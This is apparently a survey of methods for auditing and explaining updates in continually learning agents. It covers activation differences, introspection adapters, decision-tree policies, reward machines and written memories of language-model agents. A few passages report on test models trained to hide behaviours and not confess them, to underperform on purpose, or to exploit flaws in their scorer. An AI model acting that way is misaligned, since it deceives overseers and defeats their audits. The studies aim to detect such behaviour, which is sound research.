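An older proposal, *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023), bases each decision directly on past cases. It was written with medical decisions in mind, where a doctor might justify a treatment by pointing to similar patients who did well on it. The controller learns to turn each situation and possible action into a short list of numbers, then expresses that list as a weighted average of lists from past cases. It uses the same weights to average the values of those cases. If a new case is 60% like one that ended with a value of 10 and 40% like one that ended with 5, the controller values the action at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. It then chooses the action with the highest value.

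The cases produce the number that determines the choice, so they do more than illustrate it. The controller also measures how far the present situation is from any mixture of past ones, and rules out actions for which that distance is too large. For the robot, this could rule out pushing a kind of door it had never encountered.

But a trained network determines which cases count as similar, and nobody can read how it does so. If the robot retrained that network on Sunday, the same door might retrieve different cases on Monday even though no new case had been added. Sun and colleagues tested their method on fixed data from five simulated control tasks and one healthcare dataset, so this problem didn't arise. Their method explains individual decisions well, but it explains almost nothing about what changes when the network is updated.

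### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can compare two versions of a language model directly, without determining which data caused the difference. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At the first five positions of each text, they subtracted one model's activations (intermediate numbers) from the other's and averaged the results.

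The average difference is still a list of numbers, so the researchers used two methods to put it into words. They found which words the model associates with it, and they added an amplified version of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary". With the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

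An AI agent then used this material to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With up to five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the material managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with the material gave a largely complete account in 30% of cases, and the agent without it did so in 1%.

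These models had each learned one narrow thing, and the traces seem to depend on that. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during fine-tuning, the agents' average grades fell below the level that counts as identifying the purpose. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. A continually learning agent also mixes old material with new when it replays its buffer to avoid forgetting, and this may remove the signs that would let an auditor see what is new.

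### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get fine-tuned models to describe what they had learned. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic. One copy, for example, brought up basketball only if the user's message began with a particular code. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that attaches to any of the copies, to make a copy name its topic when asked. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100.

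On a scale from 1 to 5, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 for one model, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the copies without it. A second adapter summarised invented news stories from the weights almost as well. But each adapter did poorly at the other's job, scoring about 1.2. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder. This would be like learning that the robot sometimes pushes ward doors but not what triggers it, which is what the technician most needs to know.

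Three studies from 2026 extend the method. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model and nearly 600 fine-tuned copies with many kinds of behaviour, and added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and training not to confess them. At least one of an investigating agent's ten guesses was right 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't.

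Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that the original method is sensitive to how the examined model was fine-tuned, for instance how long it was trained. The adapter had memorised its training models within 300 steps. They averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models to create extra examples with almost no extra computation, which raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

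In all this work, somebody had planted the behaviour on purpose. A clinic is more likely to worry about side effects, such as a customer-service model helping with harmful requests more often after a developer trains it on harmless conversations. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how each of 213 publicly available fine-tuned models differed from its original on 1,523 safety tests. They trained adapters to report these differences, and the reports also generalised to models and kinds of harm that weren't in the adapters' training data.

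They also examined the models' internals and traced the verdict "safer" or "riskier" mainly to the original weights of late layers, which fine-tuning had left unchanged. The verdict could still be right, because those weights also process signals from the parts that changed. But a fluent report about an update is still a network's output, and needs to be checked against behaviour like any other explanation.

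### Costs and long chains of updates

These methods help an auditor most with finding out what changed. They partly explain why it changed, mostly for batches of records. Only the masks come with a tested way to reverse a change, and the reversal is approximate.

| Method | What an auditor can learn | Main cost | Sequence of updates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks (Hiraoka and colleagues) | Which groups of 5,000 records helped or harmed | Redesigning the agent before it starts learning | One long run on a single task |
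| Single-round scores (Hu and colleagues) | Which recent records strengthened an action | Small | One round at a time |
| Multi-round scores (*RL-IF*) | Which records had later effects | Training twice on each batch | Two rounds for accuracy, up to five for filtering |
| Past cases (Sun and colleagues) | Which cases support a decision | Keeping the cases and searching them at every step | None |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | The subject of narrow training | Running both versions on the same text | Two stages of training |
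| Trained self-description (Shenoy and colleagues) | Likely new behaviours, with false alarms | Hundreds of specially trained models, then little for each audit | A few stages after a fixed starting model |

Hiraoka and colleagues tested agents that made millions of small updates, so there is evidence that influence estimates can still work after a long run. But the task never changed, and the researchers leave continual learning to future work. The other tests are very short by the standards of released agents. For example, if Cursor kept producing a new version of its coding model every five hours, it would make about 1,750 versions a year.

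Some results suggest that longer chains of training stages will be harder to audit. Minder and colleagues compared models across two stages, general chat training followed by narrow fine-tuning, and found that the narrow stage accounted for most of the difference. An auditor who compared January's agent with December's might therefore see little beyond December's most specialised training. Comparing each version with the next avoids this, but many changes that are individually too small to detect could still add up to a large one.

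An adapter trained to describe a model's learned behaviours reports changes relative to a fixed starting model. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. When fine-tuning introduced them after the adapter was trained, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the starting model already had them, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. If a company retrained its adapter on each new version of an agent, older changes would gradually become part of the starting point. The adapter also had trouble with a model that had learned 52 related habits to serve a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the system that scored it. It reported 16 of the habits and never reported the aim.

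The theory behind *RL-IF* has a related limit. Its simplest version ignores how an update changes the data the agent collects next, which made almost no difference in tests over two rounds. The argument that the error stays small over many rounds assumes that the learning steps keep shrinking, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on. An agent that has to adapt to a new building next year can't shrink its steps this way.

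Most of these methods also need material that an operator must save or prepare in advance. Comparing two versions requires the old weights. Tracing influence across rounds requires the batches of experience, in order, and the intermediate versions of the policy. The masks have to be in place from the first day. If a clinic starts looking for an explanation only after the ward door has jammed, the robot may already have overwritten the old weights and experience.

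## Rules, programs and symbolic models as readable knowledge

A technician who can't read the delivery robot's weights might ask for a robot that stores its knowledge as rules or programs. These could describe how the robot behaves, what it is trying to achieve or how its surroundings work. An update would then be a changed line, but that line would explain a change in behaviour only if the robot chose its actions using the rules rather than a network.

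### Copying a network into a decision tree

Many researchers extract readable rules from a network that has already learned the task. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an influential method that trains a decision tree to imitate the network. Each leaf, or endpoint, of the tree is an action.

A tree that learned only from recordings of the network would have trouble after its first mistake, because the mistake could lead to situations the network never encountered. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds those actions to the training data and builds a new tree. It repeats this many times.

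VIPER also gives more weight in training to states where a wrong action can do more harm. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the value of the state under the network's policy minus the value of taking the worst action there. Suppose the best action at a corridor junction has a value of 6 and the worst has a value of 5, while at the top of a staircase the best has a value of 6 and the worst −94. The junction then gets a weight of 1 and the staircase a weight of 100. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that scored a perfect 21. Without the weighting, it took a tree of 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

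Bastani and colleagues then formally checked the tree's behavior, which is very hard to do with a network. A 31-node tree had played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in testing, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree, ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. Each check took less than five seconds.

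This is a good example of what people hope to gain from readable knowledge, but copying had introduced the fault, which the original network didn't have. The proof also covers only the tree, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. A clinic could rely on such a proof only if its robot ran the tree instead of the network.

### How closely a copy matches

Researchers often measure *fidelity*, the share of states in which the copy and the network choose the same action. A copy with high fidelity can still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues built an environment in which one policy differs from the best policy at a single step and earns no reward, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the maximum reward.

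*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that a copy of a Ms. Pac-Man agent chose the same action as the original 82.9% of the time and still played badly. A tree copied from a Road Runner agent matched the original's action only 54.7% of the time but played better. Although an operator would prefer the Road Runner tree as a replacement, an auditor who used it to explain the original agent would get the action wrong in almost half of all states.

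Copying a network into a decision tree gets harder when the agent has to coordinate several joints with finely graded forces. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. The tree for balancing a pole scored 488, close to the network's 500. For a simulated running cheetah, the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and for a walking figure, 1,815 against 3,917. Bastani and colleagues had come much closer to their own cheetah network, with 4,014 against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes. *ORCAID* (2026) puts a formula in each leaf to reduce the number needed, so that a leaf could set the robot's braking force in proportion to its speed. The tests in its trees can also combine several measurements. This makes the tree smaller but each line harder to read.

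An agent that keeps learning also needs a new copy after each update. Comparing the old and new trees line by line can mislead, because a small change in the data can make the tree-building program choose a different first question and rearrange everything below it. The technician might see fifty changed lines even though the update affected only one kind of door.

### Policies that consist of rules

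These problems largely disappear if the agent's actions come directly from the rules. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a decision tree directly from experience. The tree begins as a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. As the agent acts, the method uses each batch of results to refine the tree's questions and probabilities. At the end, it rounds the probabilities in each leaf so that the leaf always gives the same action.

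*SMOSE* (2024) describes decision trees by Custode and Iacca that can keep learning while in use. Their method evolves the trees and learns the values of actions by trial and error. On some simple benchmarks, these trees performed about as well as leading opaque methods. *SMOSE* also describes "soft" trees, which blend the answers of several branches and are hard to interpret. Converting a soft tree into an ordinary one can greatly reduce its performance, in which case the readable tree is again an imperfect copy of the model that learned.

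Apeldoorn (2023), in *Comprehensible Knowledge Base Extraction for Learning Agents*, organises rules as general statements with exceptions. For the delivery robot, a small set might be:

- Usually, push the door.
  - If the door is motorised, wait.
    - If the door is motorised and the power is off, push.

The robot checks the most specific rules first and moves up a level only if none match. At a motorised door during a power cut, it uses the last rule and pushes. One rule usually decides each action. Each rule's weight is how often its action occurred in the recorded situations that match the rule.

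Apeldoorn used such rules to guide agents while they learned. The agent kept a table of estimated values, extracted rules from its best behaviour so far and sometimes acted on those rules. In a demonstration with a camel-racing game, Apeldoorn deliberately gave the agent the rule "move left", although the finish was on the right. After five runs the rule set contained exceptions for moving right, and by the tenth run "move right" had become the general rule. A person could follow this correction by reading the successive rule sets. But the rules were only part of the knowledge store, and the table of values also kept changing.

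### Following a policy through training

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from networks at many points during training and measured how the rules changed. One of their test environments was a simulated warehouse in which two agents fetch requested shelves. The researchers described recorded situations using terms they had chosen in advance, such as whether the agent is carrying a shelf and how far away the nearest requested shelf is. A program then searched for a short set of rules that would lead to the recorded actions. One resulting rule is to move forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

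The *activation rate* of an action measures how well the rules account for it:

activation rate = times the agent took the action and the rules also implied it ÷ times the agent took the action

If the delivery robot waited 50 times and its rules implied waiting in 40 of those cases, the rate is 80%. The formula ignores cases where the rules implied waiting but the robot pushed. A rule set that always implied waiting would therefore score 100% for that action, so an auditor would need to count such false alarms as well.

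*Feature coverage* is the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a particular feature, such as the position of a shelf. The other two measures compare rule sets. *Syntactic distance* is 1 minus the share of rule conditions that two sets have in common for an action. *Semantic distance* is 1 minus the overlap between the actions the two sets imply in the same situations. Suppose last week's rule was "wait if the door is motorised" and this week's is "wait if the door has no handle". If the motorised doors in the clinic are exactly the ones without handles, the syntactic distance is 1 and the semantic distance is 0. The robot's behaviour won't change until it meets a motorised door with a handle or an unmotorised door without one.

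In the warehouse, the overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Most of the improvement came from the rules for loading shelves. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to describe because an agent can reach the same position in many ways, for example by turning left three times instead of right once. Even the final rules did not account for most of what the agents did.

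The distances between agents' rule sets kept changing after the reward levelled off. This suggests that the agents were still changing how they worked when their scores no longer showed it, which an auditor would want to know. With such low activation rates, however, the extraction program could have caused some of the change. Comparing rules can also miss real differences, since Liu's pole-balancing networks shared many rules but behaved very differently.

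### Goals as small automata

A robot's goal can be readable even when the policy that controls its driving isn't. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that records which steps of a task are done and determines the reward for each further step. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to fetch both coffee and mail. Its machine has four states: nothing fetched, only coffee, only mail, and both. When the agent picks up the coffee, the machine moves to the matching state, so the agent doesn't have to work out from its camera which part of the task remains.

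Suppose the delivery robot starts with a machine of three states, "fetch parcel", "deliver" and "done". It earns 10 points for reaching the ward desk with the parcel, and each move still loses it 1 point. One Monday the clinic starts requiring a nurse's signature. The robot reaches the desk and gets no points, though its machine predicted 10. Later it gets 10 points when a nurse signs at the desk. It gets none when a nurse signs in the corridor before it has reached the desk. The machine now needs a fourth state to record that the robot has reached the desk and is waiting for a signature.

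| Current state | Event | Next state before Monday | Next state after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch parcel | Parcel on board | Deliver | Deliver |
| Deliver | Robot reaches the ward desk | Done, 10 points | Get signature, 0 points |
| Get signature | Nurse signs | (no such state) | Done, 10 points |

The update explanation is short. The task has a new signature step, the missing reward on Monday caused the update, and the robot now waits at the desk instead of driving off.

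Yu and colleagues describe methods that learn such machines. One method keeps a provisional machine and revises it whenever the rewards differ from its predictions. A continually learning robot also has to date its old recordings or set them aside. In last month's recordings, the robot earned 10 points without a signature, and no machine of this kind can fit both those recordings and Monday's.

The robot keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action for each state of the machine. Written Qᵘ(s, a) for machine state u, the estimate changes as follows:

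Qᵘ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵘ(s, a) + α [r + γ max Qᵘ′(s′, a′)]

Here u′ is the machine's next state and the other symbols have their usual meanings. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1, the last move before the desk was worth −1 + 10 = 9 until Monday. After the update it leads to "get signature", whose value the robot hasn't learned yet and estimates at 0, so the new estimate for the move is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = 4. If a signature usually takes two more time steps, with a penalty of 1 point each, waiting for it is worth 8, and the estimate for the last move settles at 7. The estimates for fetching the parcel adjust in turn, but the robot doesn't have to relearn how to find the storeroom.

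The machine makes only the structure of the task readable. If the robot stores its values in a network, the technician can see that the robot is in "get signature" but not why it chose a particular parking spot in front of the desk.

### Combining goals with logic

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how an agent can combine learned tasks with "and", "or" and "not" and get the right values for the new task without further training. The tasks must share an environment and differ only in which final outcomes they reward.

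The method needs values that specify which destination the agent is heading for. An ordinary value indicates only how good an action is for the task as a whole, which usually means for reaching the nearest suitable destination. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) explains that the algebra uses extended values, Q(s, g, a), where g is the destination. During training, a large penalty for ending up anywhere other than g keeps these values separate.

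Suppose the robot is at a junction in the library and considers turning left. From there the lending desk is 4 moves away, the reading room 2 and an upstairs office 3. One task is to deliver to the ground floor, and the other to someone who can sign. Delivering to a suitable destination earns 10 points, delivering to an unsuitable one earns 0, and each move loses 1 point.

| Destination | Ground floor | Someone can sign | Both (minimum) | Either (maximum) |
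|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending desk | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading room | 8 | −2 | −2 | 8 |
| Office | −3 | 7 | −3 | 7 |

For "and", the robot takes the smaller of the two values for each destination, and for "or" it takes the larger. It then picks the best destination in the resulting column. Turning left is worth 6 if the destination must satisfy both conditions, because only the lending desk satisfies both. With ordinary values, the robot would have had 8 for one task and 7 for the other, and the minimum, 7, would have been wrong because no destination that satisfies both conditions is worth 7.

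To calculate a destination's value for a "not" task, the robot adds the value if every destination were suitable to the value if none were, then subtracts the value for the original task. For the task "not on the ground floor", the office's value is 7 + (−3) − (−3) = 7, and the reading room's is 8 + (−2) − 8 = −2.

A person can therefore read an instruction such as "ground floor and not the reading room", and the robot can use it. Logic can combine three basic tasks into up to 256 different ones. In 2022, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman extended the idea to sequences of tasks. Their agent first estimates whether it can solve a new task by combining what it already knows, and learns a new skill only if it can't. An auditor could read which old tasks such an agent combined to solve each new one. The values for the basic tasks could still be in a network, and an error in one of them would affect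 every combination that uses it.

### Models of the world

A readable store can also hold predictions about how the world works. Apeldoorn extended the rules with exceptions so that they predict the result of an action instead of recommending one. The agent makes random moves in an unfamiliar video game for a short time, extracts rules about movement, scoring and winning, and then uses them to simulate possible moves before choosing one.

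In a game about catching butterflies, the agent learned that the score usually stays the same but rises by 2 when the agent moves onto a butterfly. It also learned that the game is always lost, because it had never won during the short training period. A reader would notice this mistake immediately, but the same gap in experience would be hard to find in a neural network.

When a prediction fails, the agent corrects its rules after a single observation. If a general rule made the wrong prediction, the agent adds a specific exception. If the error came from an exception at the most specific level, the agent removes it, and replaces it if the remaining rules still give the wrong answer. Apeldoorn illustrates this with a harder, imaginary level in which a butterfly is worth only 1 point and a hornet takes away a point. After one encounter with each, the agent adds one rule for each and doesn't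 change the rest of the model. In a less predictable world, a single observation can mislead the agent. If a dropped glove jams a clinic door once, the robot could learn a false rule about that door and keep it at least until its next visit.

The agent trained on some levels of each game and then played others. It had the highest average score in five of the ten games, while three of its four competitors each came first in one. It had 40 milliseconds for each decision.

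*Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a robot that learns rules about physical objects in a similar way. The robot predicts the result of each action and starts learning when the actual result differs from its prediction. For example, after failing to lift a heavy cup, it adds the rule that a robot with a light arm can't pick up a heavy cup, and takes this into account in later plans. It also uses its rules to answer questions. When asked why it had picked up a blue cube, it answered that it had to pick up the red cube, which was below the blue one.

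To test the learning, Sridharan deleted five rules from the robot's knowledge and let it try to recover them 20 times. It recovered 78% of the missing rules exactly, and 69% of the rules it proposed were exactly right. Most of the errors were unnecessary conditions, and the figures rise to 95% and 96% if these aren't counted as errors. In scenes with real objects, 49% of the robot's plans were incorrect without the learned rules, and none were incorrect with them. When the robot was asked why it had taken an action, the learned rules raised the share of facts in its answers that matched those the designer expected from 76.3% to 95.3%. No outside participants judged the answers, so the study doesn't show whether people would find them useful.

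More recent systems write the model of the world as a computer program. In 2024, Tang, Key and Ellis introduced WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action and its reward. The program has to reproduce the agent's recorded experience and be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find some way to earn a reward. If such a plan fails, the agent has a new observation that the program didn't predict, and the language model revises the code. The agent can carry its knowledge into a related environment by editing the existing program. A code diff, which programmers read every day, then explains each update, together with the observation that made the old version fail.

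One large program can be hard to revise without breaking something. PoE-World, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead combines many small programs that each predict one aspect of what will happen. It raises each program's probability to the power of a learned weight, then multiplies the results. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that a motorised door will open when the robot waits, and another, about the clinic's closing time, gives 20%. If their weights are 1 and 2, the combined score for "open" is 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 and the score for "closed" is 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064. Dividing each by their sum gives a 36% chance that the door will open. The robot can learn a new regularity by adding a small program, and can reduce an old program's influence by lowering its weight. But a changed weight is less informative than a changed line of code, because its effect depends on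 all the other programs that apply.

Sutton and colleagues proposed a different way of dividing up knowledge in Horde, a 2011 system for a mobile robot. Horde learns many small predictions in parallel from the same stream of experience. Each prediction is the answer to a precise question, such as how many time steps the robot would take to stop if it braked now. The question specifies a way of behaving, a signal to add up and a condition for when to stop adding. Anyone can read the question and compare the answer with what happens, but the answer comes from learned weights, so Horde is only partly a readable store. If the predicted stopping time rises from 5 steps to 9 when the robot enters the library, a technician can see the change without knowing how the weights produce the number.

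Tests on sequences of tasks are still fairly modest. Apeldoorn's agent moved to new levels of the same game, and WorldCoder moved between related environments. Veronese and colleagues tested rules from a warehouse with 32 shelves on agents' behaviour in one with 80. The loading rules still fitted well, but the movement rules fitted less well. In all these cases the vocabulary stayed useful from one task to the next. A robot moving from a clinic to a building site would need to learn new concepts as well as new rules.

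### Vocabulary, performance, size and perception

Rules are only as readable as the terms in them. In a human study for *ReShap* (2026), participants answered questions about a decision tree using values such as 2007.798 for "Feature 4". A person could follow every branch of such a tree without learning what the agent was reacting to. The available terms also limit what an agent can learn. If the delivery robot has no term for a door's power supply, it can't form the rule "push if the power is off" and might instead collect separate exceptions for dozens of doors.

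According to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), earlier tree-based methods needed people to design the features or could handle only structured data. The paper proposes using vision-language models to supply meaningful features automatically. This could spare people much of the work, but someone would still have to check that each feature's name matches what it detects. If a feature called "motorised" actually responds to glass, a rule that uses it will mislead readers even though it matches the robot's behaviour.

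The loss of performance depends heavily on the task. Trees did well at balancing a pole but badly at controlling a walking body. In one spacecraft-landing task, Ringer and Tokic's tree outscored the network 233 to 149, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better. An operator can also use readable knowledge only for the parts of a task that suit it. The delivery robot could follow written rules about which doors to push and use a network to control its wheels. This would lose little performance, but an auditor would have to examine the wheel-control network separately.

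Size is a harder problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program can always list the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. To make trees smaller, Ringer and Tokic remove branches, run the agent again and keep an edit only if the reward doesn't fall too far. They also record each edit and its measured effect, so an auditor can see how the tree was simplified. In a spacecraft-landing task, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average score fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The score didn't fall steadily as the tree shrank; a version with 121 leaves scored only 136.8. Scores also varied widely between episodes. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people find trees with fewer leaves easier to understand.

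A program can check even a large decision tree much faster than a neural network. Bastani and colleagues took less than three seconds per state to calculate how far a state in Pong could shift before their 769-node tree changed its action. A tool for checking networks took between 12 seconds and almost 11 minutes on four states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

Finally, most of these systems leave perception to a network or assume it is already solved. The Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the image on the screen. Sridharan's robot uses neural networks for part of its vision. Yu and colleagues note that methods for learning reward machines tend to assume events are detected without error, which is hard to achieve in practice. If the delivery robot's camera network mistakes a swing door for a motorised one, the robot will wait in front of it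 and give "the door is motorised" as its reason. This explanation is faithful, because the robot did apply its rule for motorised doors, but what it says about the door is false. If the camera network keeps learning, the robot's behaviour can also change while its rules stay the same.

Even so, this division makes faults easier to find. A technician can test the camera network on a hundred labelled pictures of doors and count its mistakes, then give the rules the correct labels and see whether the robot still waits. If it pushes instead, the fault was in the camera network, and the rules don't need to change.

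## Written memories and skills in language-model agents

Most rule-learning systems can use only the terms a designer chose for them. A language model can write a lesson in ordinary words and reread it before the next task, so a developer can leave the model's weights fixed and let the agent learn entirely by writing text or code. Suppose a language model now plans the delivery robot's trips, and its harness keeps a folder of notes.

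### From one attempt to the next

On Tuesday the robot pushes the pharmacy door, which jams until a nurse frees it. The harness keeps a step-by-step record of the attempt, called *raw experience*, which includes the request, what the robot observed, what it did and how the trip ended.

After the delivery, the model reads the recording and extracts a lesson, which is *condensed experience*. One such system, described in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), instructs its model to write one to three lessons about specific actions and forbids vague advice such as "communicate better". The robot's lesson might be "The pharmacy door is motorised, so wait for it to open." In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026), the model looks at four attempts at the same problem before it writes a lesson, so the lesson should be less likely to rest on a chance event.

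The model then merges the lesson with its earlier notes. The folder already contains a note about waiting at the ward door, which is also motorised, so the model could replace both notes with "Wait at motorised doors." Unlike the old notes, the new rule covers doors the robot has never encountered.

On Wednesday somebody asks for another delivery to the pharmacy. The harness retrieves notes that seem relevant, often by converting the request and every note into lists of numbers and picking the notes whose lists are closest to the request's. It puts those notes in the model's context, the model acts, and the harness records the new attempt.

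Retrieval can fail even when the notes are good. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before it saw each task. The right rule reached the agent on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle came back and the rule was available, or 26%. Anyone who inspected the store would have found nothing missing. An auditor therefore needs a log of which notes the harness retrieved for each task, as well as the notes themselves. (Whether the model then acts on a note it has read is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

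### The cycle as a formula

Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, write the agent's knowledge as K = (M, F). M is memory, which holds recordings, facts and the relationships between things. F is a set of skills, such as procedures and rules of thumb. After each attempt, the agent updates its knowledge:

K_new = Φ(K_old, ξ, g)

Here ξ is the recording of the attempt, g is the goal, and Φ is the learning function. Φ can add, update, delete or combine entries. For example, the robot adds the note about the pharmacy door, updates it if it finds that the door takes ten seconds to open, and deletes it if the clinic removes the motor. When the robot writes the general rule about motorised doors, it combines two notes into one.

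The store remains readable after any of these operations, but combining notes makes an auditor's work harder because it removes the old notes, which an addition would leave in place for comparison. Unless the new rule links back to the two recordings, nobody can tell that it is based on experience with only two doors.

Cai and colleagues also define the value of stored knowledge for a new task T:

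V(K, T) = J(T, π with K) − J(T, π₀)

J is performance, and π₀ is the same agent without the stored knowledge. If the robot completes 90% of its deliveries with its notes and 80% without them, V is 10 percentage points. If in a new building it completes 60% with them and 70% without them, V is −10 points. This is negative transfer, which Cai and colleagues treat as a signal to revise or prune the notes. However, V measures the effect of the whole store, so a harmful note can go undetected among twenty useful ones. Finding it would mean removing notes one by one and rerunning the tasks each time.

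### Recordings, lessons, code and wikis

The same experience can end up in quite different written forms.

| Form | Example for the robot | What a reader can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw experience | The full log of Tuesday's trip | Establish what happened | Long, and contains no conclusion |
| Condensed experience | "Wait at motorised doors" | Understand and dispute the lesson | May be wrong or leave out a condition |
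| Skill kept as code | A function that stops, waits ten seconds and checks the door | Run it and test it | Can fail outside the situation it was written for |
| Linked wiki | A page on doors, with links to each building and to past jams | Follow connections and sources | Takes work to build and maintain |

Voyager, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known early agent with a library of skills written as code. It played Minecraft by having a language model with fixed weights write short programs. If a program failed, the model received the error messages and the state of the game and tried again. Once the model judged that the program had completed its task, Voyager saved it with a description, and later programs could call it.

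Code is less ambiguous than prose because a computer has to be able to run it. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that free-form notes become stale, redundant or inconsistent as they accumulate, and that large collections are hard to validate or audit. Its system therefore stores experience as executable code about the objects in the environment. A technician could test the robot's waiting function on a hundred recorded doors, but couldn't run the note "be careful at the pharmacy" on them. But much of what an agent learns doesn't fit into a function. For example, a nurse's preference for deliveries before the morning round is easier to write in a sentence.

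### KEEL and the evidence for each lesson

An agent that draws lessons only from the overall result of a task will store some bad habits and discard some good methods, because it can succeed despite mistakes and fail after doing most things right. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a system meant to prevent this by tying each lesson to individual checks on the agent's work.

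Suppose an agent has to calculate quarterly totals from a spreadsheet, save them in a new file and leave the original unchanged. Before the agent starts, KEEL copies the requirements from the instructions into a list. After the agent's single attempt, a verifier (a program that tests the result) finds that the new file exists and the totals are right, but the original has changed.

A language model called the Analyzer reads the recording alongside these results. It writes one item of evidence for each check, links it to what the agent did, and rates its confidence. A passed check supports only the property it tested, so the correct totals aren't evidence that the agent handled the files properly. If a check is inconclusive, for instance because the test environment broke, KEEL doesn't learn from it.

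KEEL turns passed checks into skills and failed checks into lessons. A skill must state when it applies, what to do, how to verify the result and what its limits are, and each of its claims must cite checks and actions. A *diagnostic* lesson records what went wrong, for example that the original file changed, and how to look for this next time. A *corrective* lesson gives an instruction, such as "save to a new file", and is allowed only if there is direct evidence of the cause. Language models propose the skills and lessons, but deterministic code validates them before they enter the store.

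Each claim in a skill also has a status. The agent completed only part of the spreadsheet task, so a claim about how to calculate totals starts as a *draft*, which the agent can't see. If another task independently supports the claim, it becomes *provisional* and visible to the agent. If the agent later uses it and passes the relevant checks, it becomes *confirmed*. If there is direct evidence against a claim, it becomes *contradicted*, and KEEL hides it from the agent but keeps it on file. When a claim is corrected, the new version gets a new identifier and the old version becomes *retired*, so an auditor can see the earlier claim and the evidence that changed it.

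Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on SkillFlow, a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families, in which the tasks get harder and the agent carries its knowledge forward. They compared KEEL with an agent that kept nothing between tasks and, for three of the models, with SkillFlow's own method for writing skills.

| Model | No stored knowledge | SkillFlow's method | KEEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 53.6% | 65.7% |
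| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | not tested | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | not tested | 28.9% |

The gain for Opus 4.6 is large, at 36 extra tasks. GPT-5.4 gained only seven, and because the agent attempted each task once, chance could account for much of that. The timing of KEEL's advantage supports the view that the agents were learning. KEEL and SkillFlow's method had the same pass rate on the first task of each family, when the agents had nothing to remember, but KEEL was ahead by an average of 6.2 percentage points on the second to eighth tasks.

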